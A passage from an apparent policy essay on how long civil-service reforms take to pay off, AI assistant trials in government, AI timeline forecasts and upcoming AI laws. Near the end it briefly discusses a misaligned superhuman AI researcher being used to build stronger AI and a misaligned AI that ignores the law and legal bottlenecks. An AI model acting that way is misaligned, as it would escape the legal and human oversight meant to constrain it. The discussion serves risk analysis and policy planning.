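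The second mechanism is premature load-bearing, which means giving an agency more work than it can yet do. Suppose the Permit Office has enough trained inspectors to check 100 factories a year properly, and the government orders it to check 500. The inspectors start signing certificates for factories they have not visited. Once that becomes normal, the office no longer checks even 100 properly, so the extra work has left it less capable than before.

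Several of Williams's cases look like milder versions of this. Zambia's finance ministry often gave ministries only 65 per cent of what their work plans would cost. When the government brought back performance contracts for permanent secretaries in about 2015, it took the targets from an overambitious national plan, and almost all the secretaries scored badly. Reform can itself add to the load. *Repetitive reform*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, reports research suggesting that the strain of successive reforms accumulates when staff have no time to recover between them. Officials in Williams's six countries commonly had four reforms under way at once.

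A government that expects transformative AI within a few years may be tempted to open an AI agency too quickly and then give it duties before it has hired people who can perform them.

### When a new government takes over

A reform that has taken hold can still be undone, most obviously when the government changes. In his book, Williams compared the start and end dates of reforms with election dates and found no clear pattern, although many of the end dates are uncertain. This evidence is too weak to support the claim by Phillips and Williams that tying a reform to one leader guarantees its reversal when the leader moves on. In Senegal, President Sall's government took over the reform plan of the president he had just beaten and relaunched it under a new name, with the same components and even the same diagram. SERVICOM nearly stopped work after Obasanjo left office in 2007 and British funding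 ended in 2009, but it found other money and survived.

A new party can do damage by replacing staff, even when no reform is repealed. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, measured this in Brazil, where mayors control many local schools and can replace the people who run them. They used a regression discontinuity design like Ornaghi's, comparing towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won.

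In Brazilian towns where a new party took over, municipal schools replaced more of their head teachers and teachers, and pupils' test scores were slightly lower, by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, in the year after the election. Schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control had no extra turnover and no drop in scores, so it is unlikely that something else about the new mayors, such as their effect on the local economy, caused the fall. Turnover mattered in much the same way at the Post Office, which improved when fewer clerks lost their jobs after elections.

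### The American changes since 2025

The largest current test is in the United States, where the federal workforce shrank by 10 per cent in the first year of President Donald Trump's second term, according to Pew Research Center. In January 2025 Trump also ordered the creation of a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for permanent officials whose work influences policy. Officials in these posts lose the right to appeal against dismissal to the independent board that hears other employees' cases. OPM estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the workforce, and issued the final rule in February 2026. No post moves into the category until the president issues another order saying which posts are covered. Federal employees' unions sued over the plan soon after the original order.

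The government argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that officials who help make policy should answer to that president. It says that dismissal procedures are so slow that managers rarely use them, even against people who perform badly or obstruct instructions. It also says these will remain career posts filled on merit, and that the rule forbids patronage and loyalty tests.

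Critics argue that a ban on political dismissals does little if dismissed officials cannot appeal to an independent body. They also expect officials who can be easily dismissed to stop giving unwelcome advice, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Research does not settle the dispute. The Post Office and Brazilian results support the critics' view that replacing staff for political reasons does harm, but they concern letter carriers and teachers, who do not make policy. In Chile, hospitals improved after the government changed how it chose and paid their chief executives, so replacing the people at the top can bring gains. Zambia's permanent secretaries are perhaps the closest parallel, since their government also reduced senior officials' job security in the name of performance. It got more political control but no working system for judging performance, although nobody measured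 the effect on the ministries' work.

### Whether capability is lost faster than it is built

Capability probably disappears faster than it builds up, at least in a single office. Merit rules took about five years to have their full effect in American post offices and police departments, while Brazilian test scores fell within about a year of a change of party. Zambia's charters faded in a year or two.

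Governments can also lose staff faster than they can replace them. If a government loses 10 per cent of its staff in a year, and hiring then exceeds departures by 2 per cent of staff annually, it would take a little over five years to return to the original number. Many of the replacements would also be new to the work, and would need ten years at an agency to match the experience of an official who had spent ten years there. An agency can recover much faster if it rehires the people who left, but that gets harder as they settle into other jobs.

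The imbalance is less obvious for whole countries. Most of the developing countries that Andrews and colleagues rated lost capability after 1996, but the typical decline was gradual. Removing protections can also be slow, as with the American rule, which took just over a year from the president's order.

If losses come quickly, preventing them should bring benefits sooner than building something new, because the benefit begins on the day the loss would have happened. An agency could start without a new law, for example by renewing a few specialists' contracts before they expire. The benefit is hard to see, though, because it consists of departures and mistakes that did not happen. There is also no benefit if the loss was never going to happen, and protecting a weak team does not make it stronger.

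Protections can also be undone. Trump first created a version of the new category in October 2020, and President Joe Biden revoked it three months later. OPM did not issue a rule strengthening officials' protections until April 2024, and the February 2026 rule replaced it less than two years later. An act of Congress would have been harder to reverse, but Congress did not pass one in the four years between Trump's terms.

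## Whether emergencies and AI tools can shorten the wait

Most of the delays measured so far occurred in ordinary times and in offices without AI. Governments could push a reform through much faster in a crisis, and officials with good AI tools might need less time to change how they work. Either could allow a reform that looks too late to produce results in time.

### What an emergency speeds up

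When David Lloyd George became prime minister on 7 December 1916, Britain had been at war for over two years, and its Cabinet of more than twenty ministers still met without anyone taking minutes. Two days later a War Cabinet of five held its first meeting, and Maurice Hankey recorded its decisions. Hankey's staff became the Cabinet Office, whose purpose, according to Romeo, was to bring order to the war effort and get departments working together.

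Lloyd George gained this speed by setting aside the full Cabinet, a step that needed no vote in Parliament. The full Cabinet returned in 1919, but the office stayed, and Romeo is Hankey's fourteenth successor. Hankey could start at once because he already ran the secretariat of a defence committee and brought its staff and methods with him. Nobody measured whether the government's decisions improved, so we can date the reform's adoption but not its payoff. The Haldane committee, which dealt with the harder problem of how to divide work among departments, did not report until 1918.

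Britain bought its Covid vaccines almost as quickly. The government announced a Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April 2020, and on 8 December a hospital in Coventry gave the first dose outside a trial. To save time, ministers ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the medicines regulator used an emergency power to allow one without a full licence. But scientists had already spent years on the underlying technology, and the National Health Service already vaccinated millions of people against flu every winter. The government closed the taskforce in 2022 and passed its work to permanent bodies.

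In both cases, capable people were waiting for permission, money or a clear instruction. Suppose the Permit Office's inspectors could check 150 factories a year but check only 100 because each visit needs three signatures. A minister who drops two of the signatures could get the extra checks started within weeks. Checking 300 would require more inspectors, and training them would take about as long in an emergency as at any other time.

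California's unemployment agency had no such reserve. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, worked there in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had overwhelmed it with claims. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) reports that a handful of the agency's 5,000 staff understood individual pieces of its computer systems, and nobody understood the whole. The agency had by then spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement.

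Emergency hiring powers have the same limit. Ordinary federal hiring can keep good people out. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, then applied for a job there. A personnel officer rejected him after failing to recognise the programming tools on his résumé as the experience in the job description. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in several times.

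When the Biden administration wanted AI specialists, OPM gave agencies "direct hire authority", which lifts some of these restrictions, but Pahlka wrote in September 2024 that the hiring surge seemed to be falling short. She thought a bigger problem than pay, which many people blamed, was that agencies didn't know what they would use AI for. They had outsourced so much of their work that they asked their vendors instead. Direct hire authority makes it easier to hire someone like Cable, but it doesn't help an agency recognize that it needs him.

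The successes are probably better known than the failures, so emergencies look more useful than they are. Nobody can schedule an emergency, and if AI caused one, the wait for reform to pay off would begin only after the government needed the capability.

### How much time AI assistants save

Governments can give AI tools to their existing staff without waiting for a crisis. In the largest British trial, which ran for the last three months of 2024, 20,000 people in twelve public bodies received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text inside office software. More than 80 per cent were using it within about a month. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

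That average comes from a survey in which 7,115 users chose from time ranges that ran from under five minutes to more than an hour. Nobody timed them, and there was no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 2,535 staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 of the 3,549 who had it. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Most users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the trial had no baseline measurements, so some of the gap may have existed already. The trial also left out front-line staff, such as those in Jobcentres.

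If each person in a unit of 50 saves 26 minutes of a 7.4-hour day, the unit gains the working time of nearly three extra people. That is a decent return for a software licence, provided the estimate is right and staff spend the saved time on the unit's work.

Programmers reported larger savings. *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, a British government announcement, reports savings of almost an hour a day for more than 1,000 technical staff. But Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* cites the trial report's warnings that savings on different tasks may overlap and that users may have been too optimistic.

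The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows most clearly how much these estimates depend on what researchers count. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 30 per cent of them to randomly chosen staff. For a week, participants logged each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time as a loss if participants had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

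### Whether the work got better

The Central Bank of Ireland ran a better test, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). Each of 143 staff chose either to answer questions about an insurer's financial report or to analyse a large set of insurance data. The researchers then decided at random who could use an AI tool, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used it.

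On the report task, people with AI took 33 minutes, compared with 50 for those without it. Their answers scored 17 per cent higher, or about 12 per cent higher after adjusting for background and earlier scores. Those who had done worst on a practice task gained most. On the data task, people with AI scored 12 per cent lower and were no faster.

The Department for Business and Trade saw a similar split when it observed eleven people working. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. They were slower and less accurate with a spreadsheet. They made slides faster, but the slides were worse. With so few people, differences in individual skill could explain much of the variation.

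| Trial | Comparison | Time saved | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government Digital Service | none | 26 minutes a day | users' opinions only |
| Department for Work and Pensions | similar staff without Copilot | 19 minutes a day | about half a point higher on a 7-point scale, by users' own ratings |
| Department for Business and Trade, observed tasks | five people without Copilot | large for summaries, negative for spreadsheets | better summaries, worse spreadsheets and slides |
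| Central Bank of Ireland, report | random assignment | 34% | 17% higher |
| Central Bank of Ireland, data | random assignment | none | 12% lower |

All of these trials used models from 2024 or early 2025. Far more capable models have come out since, so the poor results with data are probably out of date. Current systems can also carry out whole tasks by themselves, which none of these trials tested and which could save much more than half an hour a day.

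None of the trials measured what agencies deliver. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users spent the saved time on strategic work, while others attended training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

The time an AI assistant saves may not shorten the public's wait, even when staff use it well. If a factory permit takes 60 days, two for a clerk's drafting and 58 in the queue for an inspection, an assistant that halves the drafting time still leaves the factory owner waiting 59 days. If the queue were at the clerk's desk instead, the same assistant might clear it in a few months. An agency has to know where its own delays occur before it can tell which result to expect.

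Evaluation is slow too, and a minister who waits for it will usually be reading about a tool that staff no longer use. The Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox, an AI tool it had built itself, from December 2024 to March 2025. By February 2026 it had turned Redbox into a different product with separate tools for particular jobs, according to its *From Redbox to Assist* (2026). The evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial*, came out on 28 September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended, and by then the government had also replaced the department.

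### Training and hiring with AI

InnovateUS, an American non-profit, has trained more than 250,000 public servants in AI and related skills. Its October 2026 report uses about 106,000 pre-course surveys and 67,000 post-course surveys. According to *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026), 51 per cent of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14 per cent had tried it only outside work. Among the non-users, 28 per cent thought it did not apply to their job, 23 per cent did not know how to use it, and 19 per cent were not sure they were allowed to and so needed an answer from their employer more than a course.

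Participants, especially beginners, were better able to imagine uses for AI in their jobs after the training. Government Technology reports that a New York State pilot using the same courses raised confidence by 36 per cent. But greater confidence does not show that people perform better, and people who signed up for a course are not typical of the workforce. In Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, the InnovateUS team treats the effect on services as an open question.

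The same article describes what can go wrong without training. A child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. This may well have saved time, but the worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the draft played down signs of danger.

AI training can reach a great many people in about two years, much faster than hiring into vacancies can renew a workforce. Nobody has yet measured a payoff from this training, so its payoff lag is unknown.

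OPM also wants agencies to use AI to hire faster. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo dated 27 August, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told them they might be losing efficiency and quality by not adopting it. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) put the average time to hire at 87 days, down from 101 in 2024 but still a week over the 80-day target. AI may not explain much of the fall, since agencies were hiring far fewer people than usual.

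One new tool drafts job descriptions, a task that OPM's *Hiring Is Hard* calls one of the most stubborn bottlenecks. Others can screen résumés. A language model would very likely have flagged Cable's experience as relevant, so the gain in quality could matter more than the days saved. ExecutiveGov reports that OPM generally treats these uses as lower-risk if an authorised official independently reviews the output. That review limits how much time the tools can save. If an official can properly review twenty applications a day and software screens two thousand overnight, most of them will either wait for the official or get only a cursory review.

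### Which parts of the lag AI could shorten

AI can help with the paperwork of adopting a reform, such as drafting a bill or comparing it with existing law. However, difficulty in drafting does not explain why Congress took eighteen years to pass the Pendleton Act. Legislators have to want a reform, and a union has to consult its members before it agrees to new working conditions. Federal regulations take four years on average, according to a GAO estimate that Pahlka cites. AI could summarise thousands of public comments in an afternoon, but the public still needs time to write them, and opponents can still sue.

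Rollout should be quicker for software than for examinations, since every employee can get a licence on the same day. It is slower when AI has to fit into how an agency handles its cases. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that American states had set up rules and experiments quickly but were slower to use AI at scale and measure its effects. It also predicts that a state will repeat much of this work for AI agents after doing it for chatbots. If each generation of AI needs its own preparation and a new one arrives every year, an agency that takes two years to roll one out will always be behind the latest generation.

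AI may help most with changes in practice, partly because it could sort real rules from imagined ones. The US tax agency has about 60,000 fax machines, according to UX Magazine's *Friction Is the Feature*, an interview with Pahlka. Almost certainly no law requires them. Someone probably wrote a memo decades ago that called fax the most secure method, and staff have treated it as binding ever since. Pahlka calls this "folk law". An AI system could search the statutes, regulations and memos in a few hours and report that no such rule exists, but a manager would still have to be willing to act on the answer.

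That takes trust, which seems to lag well behind use. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 Scottish public servants, many of whom used AI at work. On average, they rated their trust in it at 4.5 out of 10, and they described the rules on using it as full of grey areas. The survey is small, and some distrust is healthy, since officials who don't check AI's work may repeat the mistake in Victoria. But AI saves little time if officials recheck everything it produces.

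Case handling is the most likely route to better performance. An agency that processes routine applications could have AI prepare each file and officials make the decision, and the public might notice the improvement within months. Legal accountability becomes harder to maintain as AI does more of the deciding. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that new technology has repeatedly made American agencies more sophisticated and so harder for courts and Congress to understand. The law has responded by adding procedures, which slow the agencies without giving elected politicians real control. If that happens again, agencies will spend some of the time AI saves documenting how they used it.

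### Whether agencies must reform before they can use AI well

There is a case for skipping traditional reform. Much of it aims to recruit better people into government, which takes years because vacancies are scarce. AI raises the ability of the people already there, and in the Irish trial it helped weaker performers most. The tools also improve with each new model, without new laws or recruits. On this view, a government with a short timeline should buy the best tools it can and leave pay scales unchanged.

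Pahlka thinks that agencies will be unable to use the tools well until they have fewer rules and more competent staff. She argues that rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. The federal law on information security lists about 300 safeguards, and a team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its software, but she writes that teams routinely have to apply all 300. Everyone in the chain of approval has to sign, and most of them lack the expertise to judge which safeguards matter. They could be blamed for a breach if they agreed to leave one out, but not for a delay. Applying the full list can add months or even years to a project, and takes time away from the testing that would make the software secure.

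She calls this a "cascade of rigidity" and expected it to happen with rules on AI too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for public consultation, studies of fairness, and ways to appeal and opt out. Read literally, these reasonable-sounding requirements might have applied to the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the Postal Service since the 1960s. One official who had absorbed the message that AI was risky told health researchers that they could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out most data analysis.

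Old rules also hinder new ones. When an earlier order required agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of the 25 agencies in one review reported serious data problems, largely because other laws restrict what data they may collect and share.

Pahlka doubts that loosening the safeguards would achieve much on its own, and she does not want to abolish them. She compares the debate to arguing about the safety features of cars while nobody teaches people to drive. She proposes asking an agency what stops it from delivering, removing that obstacle, and hiring people who understand how its services work. For one agency, the remedy was a fund that would let it move money between projects.

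Pahlka chose her cases, drawn from her own experience and other people's reports, to illustrate her argument, so they cannot show how common the problem is or how much faster a reformed agency would adopt AI. The policy has also changed since she wrote. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OPM now presses agencies to use more AI. If AI-specific rules were the main obstacle, adoption should have become much easier. Her account implies a smaller change, because the older rules, the chain of signatures and the shortage of knowledgeable staff remain. Blake cites a Gallup finding that fits her account. At the end of 2025, only 37 per cent of public-sector organisations had a defined AI strategy, against 53 per cent in the private sector.

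The case for skipping reform is strongest for tools that one official can use within the existing rules, such as an assistant that summarises documents. In the British trials, thousands of people were using such tools within weeks, without any reform. Pahlka's case is stronger for anything that changes how an agency makes decisions, because someone has to redesign the process, obtain the data and answer for the result. Those uses probably matter more to the public. As models improve, a larger share of the delay will come from signatures, statutes and missing knowledge rather than from the software.

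But "reform first" shouldn't mean waiting for a whole programme to finish. An agency could start with one service, find out which rule or missing skill blocks the AI tool there, and fix that. If the obstacle is folk law, the fix might take a week. If it is a statute, the agency will at least know which one to ask Congress to change.

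## When transformative AI may arrive and what governments must do by then

A civil-service reform that takes five years to pay off would do so well before some possible arrival dates for transformative AI, but too late for others. Forecasters have recently published fairly exact dates, but for different milestones. Most of these milestones would come before the change in society that Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires.

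### Which milestones the forecasts date

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
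- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

All of them expect SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times. Under their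 own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance.

They then projected when SAR would arrive in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated points to late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains point to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 using only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. The estimates are fairly close, but several rely on evidence about Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check much of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

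Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

METR's best-known measure shows a trend and does not date any milestone. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track models' "time horizon", the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now reaches up to 27 hours for public models and doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, models would manage tasks of about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in November 2027 and 2,700 hours (well over a working year) in November 2028.

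The trend holds up well when other people redo the statistics. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, that error shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

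Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Some of the early progress was therefore easier than it looked, but this does not account for the gains on longer tasks.

### Whether the trend carries over to ordinary work

A more serious doubt is whether success on test tasks predicts success at a job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

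If real work followed the same trend from further back, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about eighteen months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. He also discusses the objection that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead of the other two companies.

AI also does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers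 that AI agents had written. Advising a minister is more like writing those papers than like coding.

Recent experience favours people with short timelines, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. These forecasts concerned what AI could do, so they are a much weaker test of anyone's ability to predict how quickly society will change.

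Individual forecasters have also revised their timelines a great deal. Kokotajlo's median date for something like TED-AI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by December 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He later pushed it back, and at the start of 2026 he expected even an Automated Coder, an earlier milestone at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, only in late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, less than three months before the large revision in November. A five-year reform will probably outlast many such revisions, so it makes little sense to plan one around the most recent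 forecast.

### The chance of arrival by year

A planner needs a probability for each year, and the forecasters have published only a few. One simple way to fill the gaps is to assume that, for as long as AI has not arrived, the chance of its arriving in the next year stays the same. If h is the number of years until arrival is as likely as not, the chance of arrival within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

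The table counts from the start of 2027. The first column uses TED-AI and sets h at one year, because the middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The second treats Sentinel's date as a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028, so h is two years. The slow case sets h at ten years. It represents the view that AI will stay weak at open-ended work for a long time, and is not taken from anyone's forecast.

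| By the end of | AI Futures Project | Sentinel | Slow case | Average of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 35–65% (stated), midpoint 50% | 29% | 7% | 29% |
| 2028 | 75% | 50% (from its date) | 13% | 46% |
| 2029 | 88% | 65% | 19% | 57% |
| 2031 | 97% | 82% | 29% | 69% |
| 2036 | over 99% | 97% | 50% | 82% |

Only the range in the first row is a published probability, and the rest is inferred. The later figures in the first two columns are probably too high, because if TED-AI had not arrived by 2030, that would suggest the forecasters had misunderstood something, and the chance for the following year should fall. The average roughly allows for this by leaving a 31 per cent chance of arrival after 2031. It weights the three columns equally, and a reader who finds one much more convincing should weight it more heavily.

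The SAR forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, but whether one happens is partly up to governments. A government able to negotiate and enforce a pause could delay the date it is planning for.

### Why arrival is not one date

Even a perfect forecast of SAR would leave most of the timing uncertain. The first stage of arrival, the automation of AI research, takes place inside a few companies, and an official in a benefits office might not notice it for months. The second stage is wide use, when firms, hospitals and ministries hand over a large share of their work to AI. The third stage is years of adjustment, in which legislatures rewrite laws, workers change occupations and courts decide who is liable for what. TED-AI falls between the first two stages, because an AI that could do all white-collar work must still be deployed before it does any of it.

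The length of the first stage depends on a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three links:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, unless researchers run short of computing power for experiments.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

If all three links are strong enough, each round is faster than the last, even with no new computers, until progress reaches superintelligence. This is called an intelligence explosion. After METR's assessment, Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. He also thinks the second is stronger, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power, but he still finds it plausible that such a shortage will matter later.

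He concludes that AI research will probably be automated sooner than he had thought, but that whether an explosion follows "could go either way". Even without one, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could handle that.

The second and third stages depend on people outside the AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If AI generated ten times as many promising drugs, the regulator would have ten times as many trials to assess, and patients would have to wait while it assessed them.

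Kapoor and colleagues do not deny that AI is transformative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares it to electricity and the internet, which also changed society enormously. Kapoor and colleagues give no dates, so their view can't be checked against the table. Their view could be right even if SAR arrives in 2027.

### Whether better government would still matter after arrival

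If SAR arrives in 2027 and a civil-service reform starts producing results in 2031, the reform may be nearly useless or may still come in time for most of the work governments must do.

The argument that civil-service reform is nearly worthless starts with what could go wrong early. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a SAR (make it reliably pursue the goals they intend). They argue that using a misaligned SAR to build still more powerful AI would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built soon, and maybe the model itself. On this view, governments have to make the most important decisions by about the end of 2027: whether to pause development, how to protect the models and what to agree with other countries. A ministry with better staff in 2031 cannot undo the result of bad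 decisions. If governments choose well and superintelligence turns out to be safe, it may be able to reorganise the ministry better than any reformer.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects events at that speed to go very badly, quite possibly killing everyone. He also lists ways they might not happen, including governments or companies deciding to stop.

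The opposing case is that governments will face important decisions about AI for many years. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making each model safe would be only one of several defences. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these. A hospital will need competent administrators to keep working through a cyberattack in 2031 as much as in 2027. Institutions also affect how soon people benefit from AI. For example, a medicines agency that learned to test drugs faster could save lives every year from then on.

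An invented example shows how this disagreement affects the value of reform. Suppose a government will make 100 important decisions about AI after SAR arrives. If 90 of them fall in the first year, a reform that pays off four years after SAR can improve at most 10. If all 100 are spread evenly over fifteen years, it can improve about 73.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument about the bottlenecks that slow AI down does not cover the danger of a misaligned AI that ignores the law. A clinical trial, for example, delays a company that obeys the law but would not delay such an AI. The case for a short decisive period depends on the feedback loop continuing to accelerate, and Davidson thinks the evidence for that is far from overwhelming.

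Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This would make government ability matter for longer, because somebody would have to inspect data centres, investigate suspected cheating and renegotiate the terms as technology changed, probably for years. A reform whose benefits arrived in 2031 could help with all of that.

So capability that comes after SAR probably keeps some of its value, but less than the same capability would have had beforehand.

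### Whether human officials would still matter

If AI takes over most official work, a reform that spends years recruiting better clerks may finish just as their jobs disappear. By definition, TED-AI could do nearly all of a policy adviser's work better than the adviser.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence offers no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy", one that runs without people. There are practical reasons to agree, at least for the next few years. Somebody has to choose what an AI system should aim for when a minister's instructions conflict. Courts and legislatures also need a person to hold responsible when a decision goes wrong.

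Suppose a permit office has sixty clerks, and AI takes over so much of their work that only six people remain to instruct the system and approve its decisions. An incompetent party loyalist who used to mishandle about a sixtieth of the permits could now mishandle a sixth. This strengthens the case for choosing these officials on merit, and the reform also becomes quicker because there are only six posts to fill.

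A small staff also removes a safeguard. If sixty clerks receive an unlawful order, any one of them can object, delay or tell a journalist. Six people and an obedient AI system would probably resist less. Protection from political dismissal might therefore matter more in an automated office than in a traditional one, though none of the research on merit systems has tested this.

Reforms aimed at large numbers of routine staff, such as entrance examinations for clerks and bonuses for each case they process, look most likely to lose their value. Removing obsolete rules should remain valuable because those rules hinder AI systems too.

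### What governments have to do, and by when

Some of the work that AI creates for governments already has a date.

| Date | What falls due | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | law, with registration of developers open |
| Start of 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 takes effect | law since July 2026 |
| 31 January 2027 | minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls | White House deadline under a voluntary accord |
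| 2028 | first annual independent audits in Illinois | required by SB 315 |
| 18 months after passage | most measures in the SAFE AI Act | discussion draft in Congress |

The White House announced the January deadline on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

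No civil-service reform could affect work due in eight weeks. Even ordinary hiring is too slow. At the latest federal average of 87 days, a specialist whose recruitment began on the day of the announcement would start at the end of February. The work has to be done by people already in government, or by those it can borrow or contract. An agency that kept its few AI specialists through the 2025 cuts is in a much better position than one now trying to replace them.

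New York's law creates steadier work. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers. California already requires incident reports but allows 15 days. The shorter deadline helps only if the state has someone who can read reports as they arrive and recognise the serious ones. Changing supervision or pay when the law takes effect might speed up routine handling of reports by early 2029, but probably would not make staff better at judging which ones are serious.

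Illinois has more time, because its audits don't start until 2028, more than a year away. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Outside auditors will do the work, but the state will need a few people who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. A year is enough to create and fill a few new posts, but not to renew a whole department.

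The SAFE AI Act would demand the most from the federal government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer. Two rival proposals would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none of the three is law.

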